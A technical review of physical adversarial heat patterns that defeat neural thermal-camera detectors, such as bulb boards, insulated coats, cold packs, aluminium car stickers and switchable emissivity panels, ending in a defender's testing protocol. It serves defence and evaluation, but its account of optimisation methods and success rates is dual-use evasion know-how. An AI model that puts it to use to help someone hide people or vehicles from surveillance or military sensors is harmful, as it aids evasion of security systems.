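# Defending thermal infrared detectors against physical adversarial heat patterns

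## What a thermal camera records and how a detector reads it

Thermal infrared is the radiation that objects emit because of their temperature. Thermal cameras record it, mostly at wavelengths of 3–5 micrometres (mid-wave) or 8–14 micrometres (long-wave), as a greyscale image in which warm things usually look brighter than cool ones. The cameras work without daylight or lamps, so operators use them to guard perimeters, watch streets at night and help cars detect pedestrians. In these systems an object detector, a neural network trained on labelled images, searches each frame for people and vehicles and draws a box around each one it finds.

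A heat pattern is any arrangement of warmer or cooler areas that someone places on a target to mislead the detector. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) built what they believed to be the first heat pattern to work physically against a thermal pedestrian detector, a hand-held cardboard square studded with bulbs that cost less than five US dollars. Other groups followed with insulating material, heating film and cold packs under clothing. Most of these designs are adversarial patches, meaning bounded areas whose content, shape or position an algorithm has optimised to make a detector fail. Judging such a patch, or a defence against it, requires knowing how the camera records a warm surface and how the network turns that recording into a few numbers.

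### From surface to grey value

Every surface above absolute zero radiates, and it radiates more as it warms. For an ideal emitter, a blackbody, Planck's law gives the radiation at each wavelength, and the sum over all wavelengths grows with the fourth power of the absolute temperature. Real surfaces emit less. Emissivity, written $\varepsilon$, is the fraction of the blackbody's radiation that a real surface emits at the same temperature, and it runs from 0 to 1. An opaque surface reflects whatever it does not absorb, and at thermal equilibrium it absorbs exactly as well as it emits, so its reflectance is $1-\varepsilon$. Add the emitted and the reflected part, as Sova and Kolaříková (2025), in *Thermography Equation*, do, and the total radiation leaving the surface comes to

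$$M = \varepsilon\,\sigma T_{\text{obj}}^{4} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma T_{\text{ref}}^{4}$$

Here $M$ is the power per square metre, $T_{\text{obj}}$ is the temperature of the surface, and $T_{\text{ref}}$ is the temperature of its surroundings, both in kelvin. $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, $5.67\times10^{-8}\ \mathrm{W\,m^{-2}\,K^{-4}}$.

The reflected part can matter a great deal. Suppose a jacket with an emissivity of 0.95 and a sheet of polished metal with an emissivity of 0.1 are both at 30 °C in a room at 20 °C. The jacket sends out about 476 watts per square metre and the metal about 425, while a blackbody at room temperature would send out 419. If treated as a blackbody, the metal would appear to be at 21 °C. An attacker can therefore darken part of a person in the picture without cooling anything.

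The fourth-power law covers radiation at every wavelength, but a long-wave camera responds only to its own band. *VisionSIM* (2026), a simulator for robot sensors, keeps the two-part sum but replaces $\sigma T^4$ with the camera's response to a blackbody at temperature $T$, which is Planck's law weighted by the camera's sensitivity at each wavelength. Emissivity also changes with wavelength, which is one reason *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) describes converting an image from one infrared band to another as a very hard problem. A patch that works in one band may look different in another.

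Between the surface and the lens lies air, which weakens the signal and adds a glow of its own. Sova and Kolaříková write the radiation reaching a pixel as

$$\Phi_{\text{total}} = \tau\,[\varepsilon\,\Phi_{\text{obj}} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi_{\text{ref}}] + (1-\tau)\,\Phi_{\text{atm}}$$

where $\tau$ is the share of radiation that the air lets through, $\Phi_{\text{obj}}$ and $\Phi_{\text{ref}}$ are the object's and the surroundings' contributions, and $\Phi_{\text{atm}}$ is the contribution of the air. The last term is the same for a patch and for the coat next to it, so it cancels when one subtracts the two, and the difference between them shrinks by the factor $\tau$. At short range this hardly shows. Zhu and colleagues found that the temperature reading of a bulb did not change with distance, which they put down to the camera's own correction. The lens and the inside of the camera radiate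 as well, and *Dual Band Thermal Videography* (2025) lists them as separate parts of the signal.

The usual sensor in commercial long-wave cameras is an uncooled microbolometer, a grid of tiny membranes, one per pixel. Radiation warms a membrane, the warming changes its electrical resistance, and a circuit measures the change. *VisionSIM* puts the time constant of this response at 5–15 milliseconds, and the delay leaves a smear behind moving hot objects. The readings also drift with the camera's own temperature, so *Simultaneous temperature estimation and nonuniformity correction from multiple frames* (2023) treats each pixel's gain and offset as functions of the ambient temperature.

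Cooled mid-wave cameras use a cryogenically chilled semiconductor in which arriving photons free electric charge directly. They react faster and register smaller temperature differences than uncooled cameras, but cost much more. A heated patch also has more relative contrast in the mid-wave band, because by Planck's law, warming a 27 °C surface by one degree raises its radiation by about 4% at 4 micrometres but only 1.6% at 10. Much of the attack research uses images from a single uncooled long-wave camera model, the FLIR Tau2.

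The last step before the detector is the least physical one. A sensor typically delivers 11 or 14 bits per pixel, of which a given scene occupies a narrow part, and the camera stretches that part over the 256 grey values of an ordinary 8-bit image. This is automatic gain control. Das, Matthies and Daftry (2020), in *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras*, model it as

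$$g = \frac{I - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}$$

with $I$ the sensor's response at a pixel, $I_{\min}$ and $I_{\max}$ the lowest and highest responses in the current frame, and $g$ the grey value on a scale from 0 to 1.

If a street's surfaces range from 10 to 35 °C and the camera's gain control maps that range linearly onto grey values from 0 to 255, a coat at 28 °C gets a value of 184, and a patch four degrees cooler is 41 levels lower. When a vehicle exhaust at 90 °C comes into view, the coat falls to 57 and the patch is only 13 levels below it, although neither has changed temperature. An operator can switch the gain control off and fix the range by hand, but Das and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the environment beforehand. *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) describes most image enhancement as irreversible, so the stretch generally can't be undone later.

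Within a single frame, grey values preserve the order of radiation levels better than the differences between them. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) models the grey value as a steadily increasing function of the radiation plus an error term. As long as the error stays small, whatever radiates more appears brighter.

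### What the detector puts out, and how to score it

Most research in this field attacks detectors of the YOLO family, which process a picture in one pass, whereas two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them. YOLOv2 divides the picture into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and makes five predictions per cell, so a picture of 416 by 416 pixels yields 845 candidates. Each candidate consists of a box (two numbers for its position, two for its size), an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that the box contains an object, and a class score for each kind of object the network is trained to recognize. Software then discards candidates with low scores and, where several boxes cover the same object, keeps the one with the highest score.

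Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn. A detection counts as correct if the two boxes overlap enough. The usual measure, AP@0.5, requires their shared area to be at least half of the total area they cover. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more targets but also lets in more false alarms. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, and a perfect detector scores 1, or 100%. Some authors replace the human-drawn boxes with the detector's own output, which matters when comparing figures. Zhu and colleagues did this in their digital test, using the detector's output on unpatched images, so the unattacked detector scores 100% by construction.

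Attack success rate, ASR, looks only at targets that the detector found before the attack. In the form that Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, use,

$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s_i \ge 0.5]$$

where $N$ is the number of those targets, $s_i$ the confidence that the detector gives to target $i$ under attack, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The two measures can disagree. Imagine a patch that pushes every person's score from 0.9 down to 0.4 in a scene where nothing else scores above 0.2. The ASR is 100%, yet the AP has not moved, because every person still ranks above every false alarm, and an operator could recover all of them by lowering the threshold to 0.3. ASR also ignores false alarms altogether. A defender who reads only one of the two numbers can come away with the wrong idea in either direction.

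### Why attacks go for objectness

To hide a person from a detector, an attacker can lower the "person" class score, the objectness score, or their product. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tested all three approaches on YOLOv2 with colour photographs in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. At a fixed alarm threshold, a patch of random noise left recall at 87.14% of its unattacked level. A patch optimised against the class score reduced recall to 77.58% of that level, one against the product to 39.31%, and one against objectness alone to 26.46%.

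Suppressing a class score tends to make the detector assign the target to another class while leaving the box in place. In one run that targeted the product of the objectness and class scores, the patch came to resemble a teddy bear, a class the network knew. Thys and colleagues note that such a patch transfers poorly to detectors that were not trained on that class. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) reports the same difference for cars. Patches aimed at objectness lowered it across the whole grid, while patches aimed at the class left objectness intact and produced a wrong label. When the goal was to lower the product, the optimiser mostly lowered the class score, which was easier, and this may explain the middling result above. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) also identifies objectness as a serious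 weakness of YOLOv4.

The newer YOLOv8 has no objectness score because its designers found it redundant, as *TACO* (2024) explains. Its output stage handles class and box in separate branches, which *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) credits with keeping the two tasks from interfering during training. Removing the objectness score is not a defence, because attackers can target the class score instead. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) minimises the highest objectness score for YOLOv7 and the highest class score for YOLOv8 and YOLOv9. In a thermal detector whose only class is "person", the two scores mean nearly the same thing, because there is no other class to assign to the target.

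### The attacker's problem and the defender's

A person walks, turns and gets smaller with distance, so a patch that fools the detector in one picture is of little use. The attacker needs a single patch that works on average, over many pictures and many ways of viewing it:

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[J\big(f_\theta(A(t(p),x)),\,y\big)\big]$$

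Here $p$ is the patch and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of patches the attacker can build. A picture $x$ and its correct boxes and labels $y$ come from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $t$ is a viewing change, such as rotation, scaling, noise or a shift in contrast, drawn at random from a range $\mathcal{T}$. The operator $A$ places the altered patch $t(p)$ on the target in the picture, $f_\theta$ is the detector with trained weights $\theta$, and the loss $J$ is large when the detector's output disagrees with $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average, and $p^{*}$ is the patch that makes the average loss largest. *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (Strack, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) gives this objective without the viewing changes. In practice the attacker minimises the highest objectness score.

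An attacker's search method depends on their access to the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector's internals, so they can compute how each change to the patch alters the score and use that gradient to improve the patch. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs and must try candidate designs. Hu and colleagues kept a swarm of 50 candidates and moved each towards the best designs found so far, for ten rounds. They also added the bending of cloth to the viewing changes.

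The defender controls $\theta$. Adversarial training picks the weights that do best on the worst inputs an attacker could supply, and for small disturbances spread over the whole image the problem reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\tilde{x}-x\rVert\le r} J\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the disturbed picture and $r$ caps its distance from the original $x$. Zhao and colleagues train on a problem of this form. A patch does not fit under a small cap, because it changes a few pixels by a lot. Against patches the defender would want

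$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[J\big(f_\theta(A(t(p),x)),\,y\big)\big]$$

The maximum is now taken outside the average because the attacker wears the same patch in every picture. An attacker who could redesign the patch for each picture would do at least as well, so training on a new worst case for each picture prepares the detector for a harder problem but takes more computation. Nobody solves the inner maximum exactly, so training uses the worst case that an attack algorithm finds in the time allowed. If that algorithm is weak, the detector can look safer than it is.

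### What heat does not let the attacker do

How much an attacker can do depends on how large $\mathcal{P}$ is. An attacker targeting a colour camera can print nearly any picture. An attacker targeting a thermal camera has fewer options, because the image has only one channel, with no colour to vary, and a printer cannot produce a pattern of temperatures on cardboard.

Resolution also limits how much of a pattern the camera can record. The FLIR Tau2 spreads 640 pixels across a 45-degree view, which gives about 77 pixels per metre at a distance of 10 metres. A board 35 centimetres across, the size Zhu and colleagues used, would span 27 pixels at that distance and about five at 50 metres, so fine detail would be lost even if somebody could make it.

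A heat pattern is hard to make because heat spreads. Zhu and colleagues measured the temperature around a single bulb and found that it fell off from the centre in a bell curve. They therefore modelled the whole board as a sum of such spots and optimised only the bulbs' positions, which cut the number of adjustable values nearly a thousandfold. In a digital test, which pastes the patch into stored images, a patch with freely chosen pixels lowered the average precision (AP) of YOLOv3 by 74.57%, but it looked like noise and they could not build it. Nine spots lowered AP by 46.02%, 22 spots by 64.12% and 36 by 66.88%. The coarse patterns thus kept most of the effect, and those with 22 and 36 spots came within about ten points of the unconstrained patch.

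Materials narrow the choice further because they hold a few temperatures at best, and often just one that differs from the clothing. The cold packs that Hu and colleagues used stay near 24 °C for up to ten hours, and how dark they look depends on the warmth of everything else in view. With so few temperatures available, designers use cells that are either on or off. Strack and colleagues describe one patch of nine such cells, which allows 512 layouts, not counting where the patch is placed. The six-by-six grid of Hu and colleagues allows nearly 69 billion layouts, and its edges can also curve.

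Strack and colleagues conclude from these limits that such coarse patches may fail against a detector with any proper defence, and that digital attacks, which have no material constraints, show the most an attacker can achieve. The first claim needs to be tested by experiment. The second holds only to the extent that a pasted patch behaves like a real one, and gain control gives a reason to doubt that it does, because a hot enough object darkens the rest of the scene on a real camera while a pasted one leaves it unchanged. The lack of detail in thermal images also limits the detector, which has little besides outline and brightness to go by. In the same digital test, even a blank patch lowered AP by 29.69%.

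## The heat patterns to defend against

Published attacks create heat patterns by adding spots hotter than clothing, insulating part of the body so that it looks cool, attaching warming or cooling pastes, or covering a surface with a material that emits little infrared. All of these appear in the image as lighter or darker regions on the target. For threat modeling, the main differences are how much the attacker must know about the detector and whether one pattern works on everyone or must be redesigned for each image.

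Researchers disagree about which designs are reusable, but a defender should assume that reusable heat patterns have existed since 2021. The bulb board from that year was optimized for its average effect across all the pedestrians in the training images, so that one board would work for different people. A printed or padded coat also carries the same pattern whatever the camera angle. Hu and colleagues therefore seem too strict when they class eight earlier attacks as instance-specific, meaning tuned to a particular person, pose or frame, and present their own Universal Physical Patch Attack (UPPA) as the first universal one against infrared pedestrian detectors.

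### Added hot spots

The bulb board is a white-box attack, in which Zhu and colleagues used the gradients of YOLOv3 to place the hot spots. They filmed people walking the same route with the board, with a blank board and with empty hands. They recorded 20 videos, half of them indoors, at 3 to 15 metres and up to 45 degrees off centre. The bulbs lowered average precision (AP) by 34.48%, compared with 14.91% for the blank board. The same pattern had lowered AP by 64.12% in stored images, so the physical board had roughly half the effect.

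These attacks depend heavily on patch size. When Zhu and colleagues doubled the patch's side length in the digital test, AP fell by 95.42%, and halving it removed most of the attack's strength.

The board also worked less well on detectors it was not made for. The pattern optimised on YOLOv3 lowered the AP of two other detectors, Cascade R-CNN and RetinaNet, by 11.60% and 25.86% in stored images. When Zhu and colleagues optimised a new pattern against three detectors together, called an ensemble attack, the drops grew to 35.28% and 46.95%. A physical board with the new pattern lowered AP by 21.67% and 25.17%. Keeping the detector's weights secret therefore gives some protection, but an attacker can weaken that protection by optimising a pattern against a few public detectors.

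Later work from the same laboratory put the heat in clothing, using carbon heating elements instead of bulbs. Hu and colleagues also class this heated clothing as white-box, and as harder to notice in ordinary light than the board. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical drawbacks of active heat: warmth spreads sideways and blurs the edges of the pattern, moving air carries it off, and the power supply runs down. A guard watching the thermal image can also easily see a glowing spot. Hot spots still belong on the list because they raise grey values, while nearly all the patterns described below lower them, and there is no reason to expect a detector trained only on dark patches to cope with bright ones.

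### Insulation that masks body heat

Insulation keeps body heat from reaching the outer surface, so the covered part looks cool without any power supply. In 2022 the researchers who had used bulbs covered a whole garment with a pattern resembling a QR code, which let the wearer turn around and stay hidden. They optimised it with full knowledge of the detector. They estimated the labour at seven people over 15 days, which is discouraging for an attacker, but a rival group put the production time at about ten hours.

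That rival group wanted something simpler. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, proposed a design known as AIP, which consists of a single piece of insulating material. The material gives the same grey value everywhere, so the attacker has nothing to paint and can choose only the outline of the piece and where it goes. Wei and colleagues write the altered picture as

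$$x_{\text{adv}} = x\odot(1-M) + \hat{x}\odot M$$

Here $x$ is the original thermal image and $\hat{x}$ is an image filled with the grey value of the material. The mask $M$ is 1 at pixels that the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Defenders can use the same formula to paste patches into their own test images.

The optimiser again needs access to the detector's internals. Without other constraints, it hides every target in the digital test, but the mask comes out as scattered fragments. Wei and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the covered pixels into one piece, which a person can cut out in half an hour. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 100% to 93.60%.

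They also tested shape and placement separately. Patches of ordinary shapes in the optimised position hid 54.16% of targets, and patches of the optimised shape in random positions hid 59.68%. Ordinary shapes in random positions hid none. That is lower than most controls in this field, probably because the test images contained only people the detector had found with high confidence.

AIP's main result is an ASR of more than 90% against both a pedestrian detector and a vehicle detector in physical tests. For pedestrians, this holds in fairly easy conditions. The ASR was 94.67% for a person standing indoors, four metres from the camera and facing it, and 92.04% at ten degrees to either side. It fell to 83.38% at thirty degrees, 87.70% outdoors, 76.70% for a seated person and about the same for a person standing six metres away. Each figure comes from about 200 frames of a single 20-second recording,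 and neighbouring frames look much alike, so the results are too uncertain to justify two decimal places.

AIP also needs a new pattern for each image, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* by running the published AIP code. A defender may therefore face AIP patches of many shapes and sizes, so a filter that looks for a known outline is unlikely to work well.

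The strongest recent evidence on clothing comes from Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*. They built a three-dimensional model of a dressed person from real thermal photographs and optimised insulating patches on it over every viewing angle. The patches sit inside an ordinary-looking coat. Eight volunteers wore this coat, a coat with the same patches in random positions, and plain clothing, while turning on the spot in front of a camera. In 6,000 images, YOLOv9 missed people in the optimised coat 80.11% of the time indoors and 76.85% outdoors, compared with 26.53% and 23.03% for the random coat and 7.12% and 8.38% for plain clothing.

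These controls show how much of the effect comes from optimisation. The random coat contained as much insulation as the optimised one but was less than a third as effective. In simulation, the ASR peaked at a moderate number of insulating patches and fell slightly beyond that. Fully insulated clothing, which an earlier study by the same researchers found only weakly effective, makes a person cooler all over but leaves the human outline visible.

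The coat's ASR was above 77% from every side at a distance of five metres, and it was still 77.83% after five hours of wear. Fog and cloud made little difference, but crossing the arms covered the pattern on the chest and lowered the ASR for a standing wearer from 81.06% to 60.79%.

The coat was tested at a confidence threshold of 0.7 and AIP at 0.5, so their headline figures aren't directly comparable. Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* that the ASR of earlier attacks can fall from over 90% to below 20% when the threshold moves from 0.7 to 0.4. They are promoting a competing attack and tested their own reproductions of the older ones, but such a threshold effect is consistent with how ASR is calculated.

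Their own design is again a single insulating shape, but with a smooth outline that a gradient-based optimiser can adjust directly. The attacker needs access to the detector's internals. At a threshold of 0.5, the shape hid people in more than 88% of cases even beyond 25 metres, so a defender cannot rely on a lower threshold to detect every person.

### Pastes and cold shapes found by black-box search

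The next designs do not use gradients. HOTCOLD Block (HCB, 2023) uses wearable pastes that warm or cool small areas of the body. A search algorithm tries different arrangements and keeps those that lower the detector's confidence. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023) introduced AdvIB, which searches over the position, angle, length and colour of blocks to find ones that work from several sides. Among later attacks, AdvIC uses curves, AdvGrid uses a grid of cold strips, and AdvIG arranges simple geometric figures. All of these attacks target pedestrian detectors.

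Hu and colleagues class HCB, AdvIB, AdvIC and AdvGrid as instance-specific, but this describes how their designers searched for patterns more than any limit of the pastes. When Hu and colleagues optimised HCB again as one shared pattern, it reached an average ASR of about 45% in digital tests, compared with 55.40% for UPPA under the same rules. The older designs can therefore be made reusable by changing the search objective, though they lose some strength.

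UPPA uses curved cold packs, arranged in the same pattern for everybody. In 232 outdoor images of people wearing the packs, at distances between 4.8 and 8.4 metres, it hid 92.59% of targets from YOLOv3. In the digital test, it hid 62.42% from the same detector. A physical attack outperforming its simulation is unusual, and it probably happened here because a few cooperative people at short range, filmed with one camera, are an easier test than a varied collection of street scenes.

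Three follow-up tests matter more to a defender than the headline result. Hu and colleagues replaced their particle swarm with plain random search over the same family of shapes and still got 55.41%, seven points below the full method's 62.42%. They also varied the shade of the blocks. Black gave the best result, but white, which on a real person would mean hot areas, still reached 51.59%, and the greys in between ranged from 53.50% to 60.51%. The pattern's outline therefore seems to matter more than its temperature, and training on a single dark grey would leave a detector exposed to other shades. Finally, a larger version of the pattern reached 78.34%, compared with 62.42% at the default size.

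Black-box attacks are less alarming than the term may suggest, because the search needs a confidence score for every candidate pattern on a large set of images, and passers-by can't get those scores from a camera on a fence. In practice, an outsider would run the search on a substitute detector and hope that the pattern also works on the target. The published black-box results mostly apply to an attacker who can query the target detector freely, such as an insider or a customer who has bought the same product.

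### Convolutional detectors and transformers

How well UPPA works depends strongly on the detector. Hu and colleagues trained nine detectors on the same filtered images from FLIR v1_3, a public collection of thermal street scenes, and optimised a separate shared pattern against each detector.

| Detector | Type | Digital ASR of UPPA on FLIR v1_3 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | 89.91% |
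| Mask R-CNN | Two-stage | 85.05% |
| Libra R-CNN | Two-stage | 75.00% |
| YOLOF | One-stage | 86.45% |
| YOLOv3 | One-stage | 62.42% |
| RetinaNet | One-stage | 44.30% |
| YOLOX | One-stage | 42.14% |
| Deformable DETR | Transformer | 23.24% |
| DETR | Transformer | 20.20% |

Hu and colleagues tentatively infer from the last two rows that curved cold blocks disrupt convolutional networks more than transformers. Convolutional networks build up evidence from small neighbourhoods of pixels, so they depend on local heat contours, which the blocks break up. A transformer relates every part of the picture to every other part, so a disturbance on the torso may count for less. But Hu and colleagues note that Deformable DETR lost 72.22% of its targets on another dataset.

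The clothing study gives a stronger reason for caution. The coat pattern that Zhu and colleagues optimised on YOLOv9 alone hid only 29.75% of simulated people from DETR, which is consistent with UPPA's results. When they added Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN to the optimisation, the figure rose to 81.03%, even though DETR itself was not one of the three detectors used. For DINO, another transformer detector, it rose from 26.27% to 70.49% in simulation and from 18.55% to 57.29% with real coats. Transformers resist patterns made for convolutional networks, but they lose most of that resistance when the attacker includes a transformer in the optimisation.

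UPPA optimised directly against DETR and still reached only 20.20%. DETR may be hard to fool with cold blocks, or the search may have missed the blocks that would fool it. UPPA used a short swarm search guided only by confidence scores, which is a much weaker optimiser than gradient descent through the network. Choosing a transformer is reasonable as one defence among several, as long as the defender tests it with a white-box attack.

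Transfer figures also need careful interpretation. UPPA patterns made on YOLOv3 transferred to Faster R-CNN in 60.20% of cases and to DETR in 14.30%. Patterns made on DETR transferred to Mask R-CNN in 90.00% of cases and to YOLOv3 in 72.22%, a higher rate than the pattern made on YOLOv3 itself achieved. But both of these percentages are consistent with samples of about twenty people or fewer, apparently only those on whom the attack had already succeeded against DETR. People who are easy to hide from a difficult detector are probably easy to hide from other detectors as well.

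### Vehicles

A vehicle's heat pattern is less predictable than a clothed person's. The engine compartment can be far hotter than the doors, and the sun warms the panels facing it even when the engine is off, so the same car's heat signature changes over a day and over a journey. But a vehicle also gives the attacker a large, rigid surface, and one accurate three-dimensional model covers every car of that type.

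The most thorough vehicle test so far used low-emissivity stickers. Zhu and colleagues put thin aluminium film on two real cars of the same model, with a pattern optimised in simulation over the whole hemisphere of viewing directions. The film changes how the surface emits without changing its temperature. They give the car body an emissivity of about 0.8 and the film one of about 0.1. Take the formula for the total radiation leaving a surface, write it once for the body and once for the film at the same temperature, and subtract:

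$$\Delta M = (\varepsilon_{\text{body}}-\varepsilon_{\text{film}})\,\sigma\,\big(T_{\text{obj}}^{4}-T_{\text{ref}}^{4}\big)$$

The contrast depends on how much warmer the car is than whatever the film reflects. In surroundings at 25 °C, the difference is about 175 watts per square metre for a bonnet at 60 °C and about 22 for a panel at 30 °C. The pattern vanishes when the panel is at the same temperature as its surroundings. A clear sky is much colder than the ground in the long-wave band, so film on a roof may stay dark even on a cold car.

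The measurements show this effect, but it was small. With the engine running, the optimised stickers hid the cars from Faster R-CNN in 91.49% of the images, against 6.21% for randomly cut stickers and 0.66% for no stickers. An hour after the engine had stopped, the optimised stickers hid the cars in 88.42% of the images. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to a less distinct pattern. Automatic gain control may have limited the drop, since it stretches the remaining contrast.

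The attacker in this test knew the internals of only Faster R-CNN. In simulation, the same pattern hid the car from six other detectors in 73.35% to 95.80% of cases. The rate was 83.83% for Deformable DETR, which missed the bare car only 12.28% of the time, and this further weakens the idea that transformers are safe by design. The coat pattern optimised on YOLOv9 alone transferred far less well, hiding simulated people from nine other detectors in 26.27% to 58.36% of cases.

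The real-car test covered only one car model, in ground-level and underground car parks on a sunny day at about 25 °C, viewed from a tripod one to two metres high. Zhu and colleagues examined steep views from above only in simulation and on toy-sized cars warmed with hot water. On the toy-sized cars, the stickers reached an ASR of 84.86%, but the detector also missed 19.08% of the cars with no stickers and 35.37% with random ones, so a fair part of that figure is not due to the attack.

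AIP's vehicle result has a similar weakness. Wei and colleagues attacked a detector made for aerial photographs and succeeded in 696 of 750 video frames (92.8%). Zhu and colleagues report that the vehicle was a model car and that the method works only within about thirty degrees of a fixed view. When they transferred AIP to their simulated full-size car and averaged over all viewing directions, it hid the car from Faster R-CNN in 14.97% of cases, compared with 18.26% for random shapes. The comparison is harsh because AIP was not designed for that task, but it shows that a defender with airborne cameras can learn little from a success rate measured from one viewpoint.

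The direct evidence for drone and aerial detectors consists of simulations and small models, so a defender who relies on these detectors will have to test them on full-size vehicles seen from above. Attackers may also want to defeat an ordinary camera at the same time. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) and *MEC-Patch* (2026) describe attacks meant to do both.

### Switchable panels, nets and decoys

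Every pattern described so far is fixed once made. Chen and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, built a panel whose emissivity changes with the applied voltage, so the wearer can switch patterns when the background changes. They computed the patterns using gradients through a detector, so the attack is white-box. Besides lowering the detector's confidence, the method aims to make the features the network extracts from the target resemble those of the background.

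In digital tests the panel's patterns reached an ASR of 95.59%. In physical tests over various views and distances, fixed patterns averaged 76.55%, and switching raised the figure to as much as 91.55% in wild and urban surroundings. The benefit of switching is probably smaller than this fifteen-point difference, which compares an average with a maximum. Chen and colleagues write about protecting military equipment, but their method is based on images of pedestrians. Recognising one known pattern is of little use against a switchable panel, because the next frame may contain another.

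Materials scientists had already developed such emissivity-changing surfaces as thermal camouflage, without neural networks in mind. A panel set to match the background's radiation lowers the target's signature for any observer, human or machine. The same panel can also display a pattern that an algorithm has chosen to defeat a detector, though the target may then remain obvious to a person looking at the screen. The metal-based coatings that Zhu and colleagues review in the clothing study are also meant to lower the signature, as are thermal nets, which cover a vehicle and bring its apparent temperature closer to that of the surrounding ground and vegetation.

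This difference determines which defence can work. An optimised pattern leaves plenty of information in the image, and better training can teach the detector to use it. If a net has removed the contrast between vehicle and background, the camera has recorded nothing that training could recover, and the defender needs a more sensitive camera, another wavelength band or a different sensor. Most nets in real use will remove only some of the contrast, leaving a warm exhaust or a gap at the wheels visible. A sensible test therefore measures recall at several levels of contrast instead of treating the net as another patch.

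Heated decoys instead imitate the heat signature of a vehicle or a person so that the observer reacts to something worthless. ASR doesn't count false alarms, so a detector could report a dozen decoys and still have an ASR of zero. A defender who expects decoys should count false alarms per hour and include heated objects in the negative examples (training images that contain no real target).

### The threat list

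In the comparison below, "weights" means the attacker optimised the pattern with full access to a detector, and "scores" means the attacker could query a detector and read its confidence. The physical tests used different thresholds, cameras and distances, so their results cannot be used to rank the designs.

| Heat pattern | Effect in the picture | Attacker needs | One pattern for many images? | Physical result, or what to measure | Optimised against a neural detector? |
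|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board (2021) | Bright spots | Weights | Yes | AP down 34.48% on YOLOv3 | Yes |
| Heated clothing | Bright areas on the body | Weights | Disputed | Test with bright as well as dark patches | Yes |
| Code-patterned clothing (2022) | Dark cells all over the body | Weights | Disputed; one garment works from many angles | Test from all sides | Yes |
| AIP (2023) | One dark shape | Weights | No | People: 94.67% from the front, 76.70% seated; model vehicle: 92.8% | Yes |
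| Coat with hidden insulation (2026) | Scattered dark patches | Weights of one or more detectors | Yes | 80.11% indoors, 76.85% outdoors on YOLOv9 | Yes |
| Smooth insulating shape (2026) | One dark shape | Weights | Yes, across people and poses | Over 88% beyond 25 metres | Yes |
| HCB, AdvIB | Dark and bright blocks | Scores | Not as published | Test with mixed warm and cool areas | Yes |
| AdvIC, AdvIG, AdvGrid | Curves, simple figures or grids, mostly dark | Scores | Not as published for AdvIC and AdvGrid | Test with thin as well as compact shapes | Yes |
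| UPPA (2026) | Curved dark blocks | Scores | Yes | 92.59% on YOLOv3 | Yes |
| Car stickers (2024) | Dark shapes on bodywork | Weights of one detector | Yes, for one car model | 91.49% with engine running, 88.42% an hour after stopping | Yes |
| Switchable emissivity panel (2026) | Dark pattern that changes | Weights | Several patterns, chosen by scene | 76.55% on average when fixed, up to 91.55% when switching | Yes |
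| Panel matched to the background | Target fades | Nothing about the detector | Setting follows the scene | Recall at each level of contrast | No, lowers the signature |
| Thermal net or low-emissivity coating | Target fades, sometimes with hot gaps | Nothing about the detector | Yes | Recall at each level of contrast | No, lowers the signature |
| Heated decoy | False target | Nothing about the detector | Yes | False alarms per hour | No, imitates a signature |

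## Testing a detector before and after it is defended

The heat patterns to build or simulate come from the threat list. The test should run in a fixed order, because a defender who picks images, thresholds or patch sizes after seeing results will tend to pick ones that make the defence look better.

1. Fix the threat list. For each heat pattern, write down its size, its temperature, the viewing distances and what the attacker knows.
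2. Choose the images, and set some aside that neither the detector's training nor the attack's optimiser will use.
3. Train the ordinary detector several times and measure its AP and recall on clean images. Set the confidence threshold from the number of false alarms the operator can accept.
4. Run the controls, meaning harmless objects that cover as much of the target as the attack does.
5. Run each attack on the undefended detector. If an attack does little damage here, surviving it later proves nothing.
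6. Add the defence, then repeat the clean measurement and the controls.
7. Attack again, this time with full knowledge of the defence.

People tend to skip the clean measurement in step 6. Some defences filter the image before the detector processes it, and a filter can damage images that contain no patch. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a benchmark on colour photographs, gives clean AP averaged over eleven detectors. It was 92.70% without a filter and 86.55% with one filter that repairs images using a generative model. The operator would therefore lose about six points of AP in everyday use, even if no attack ever came.

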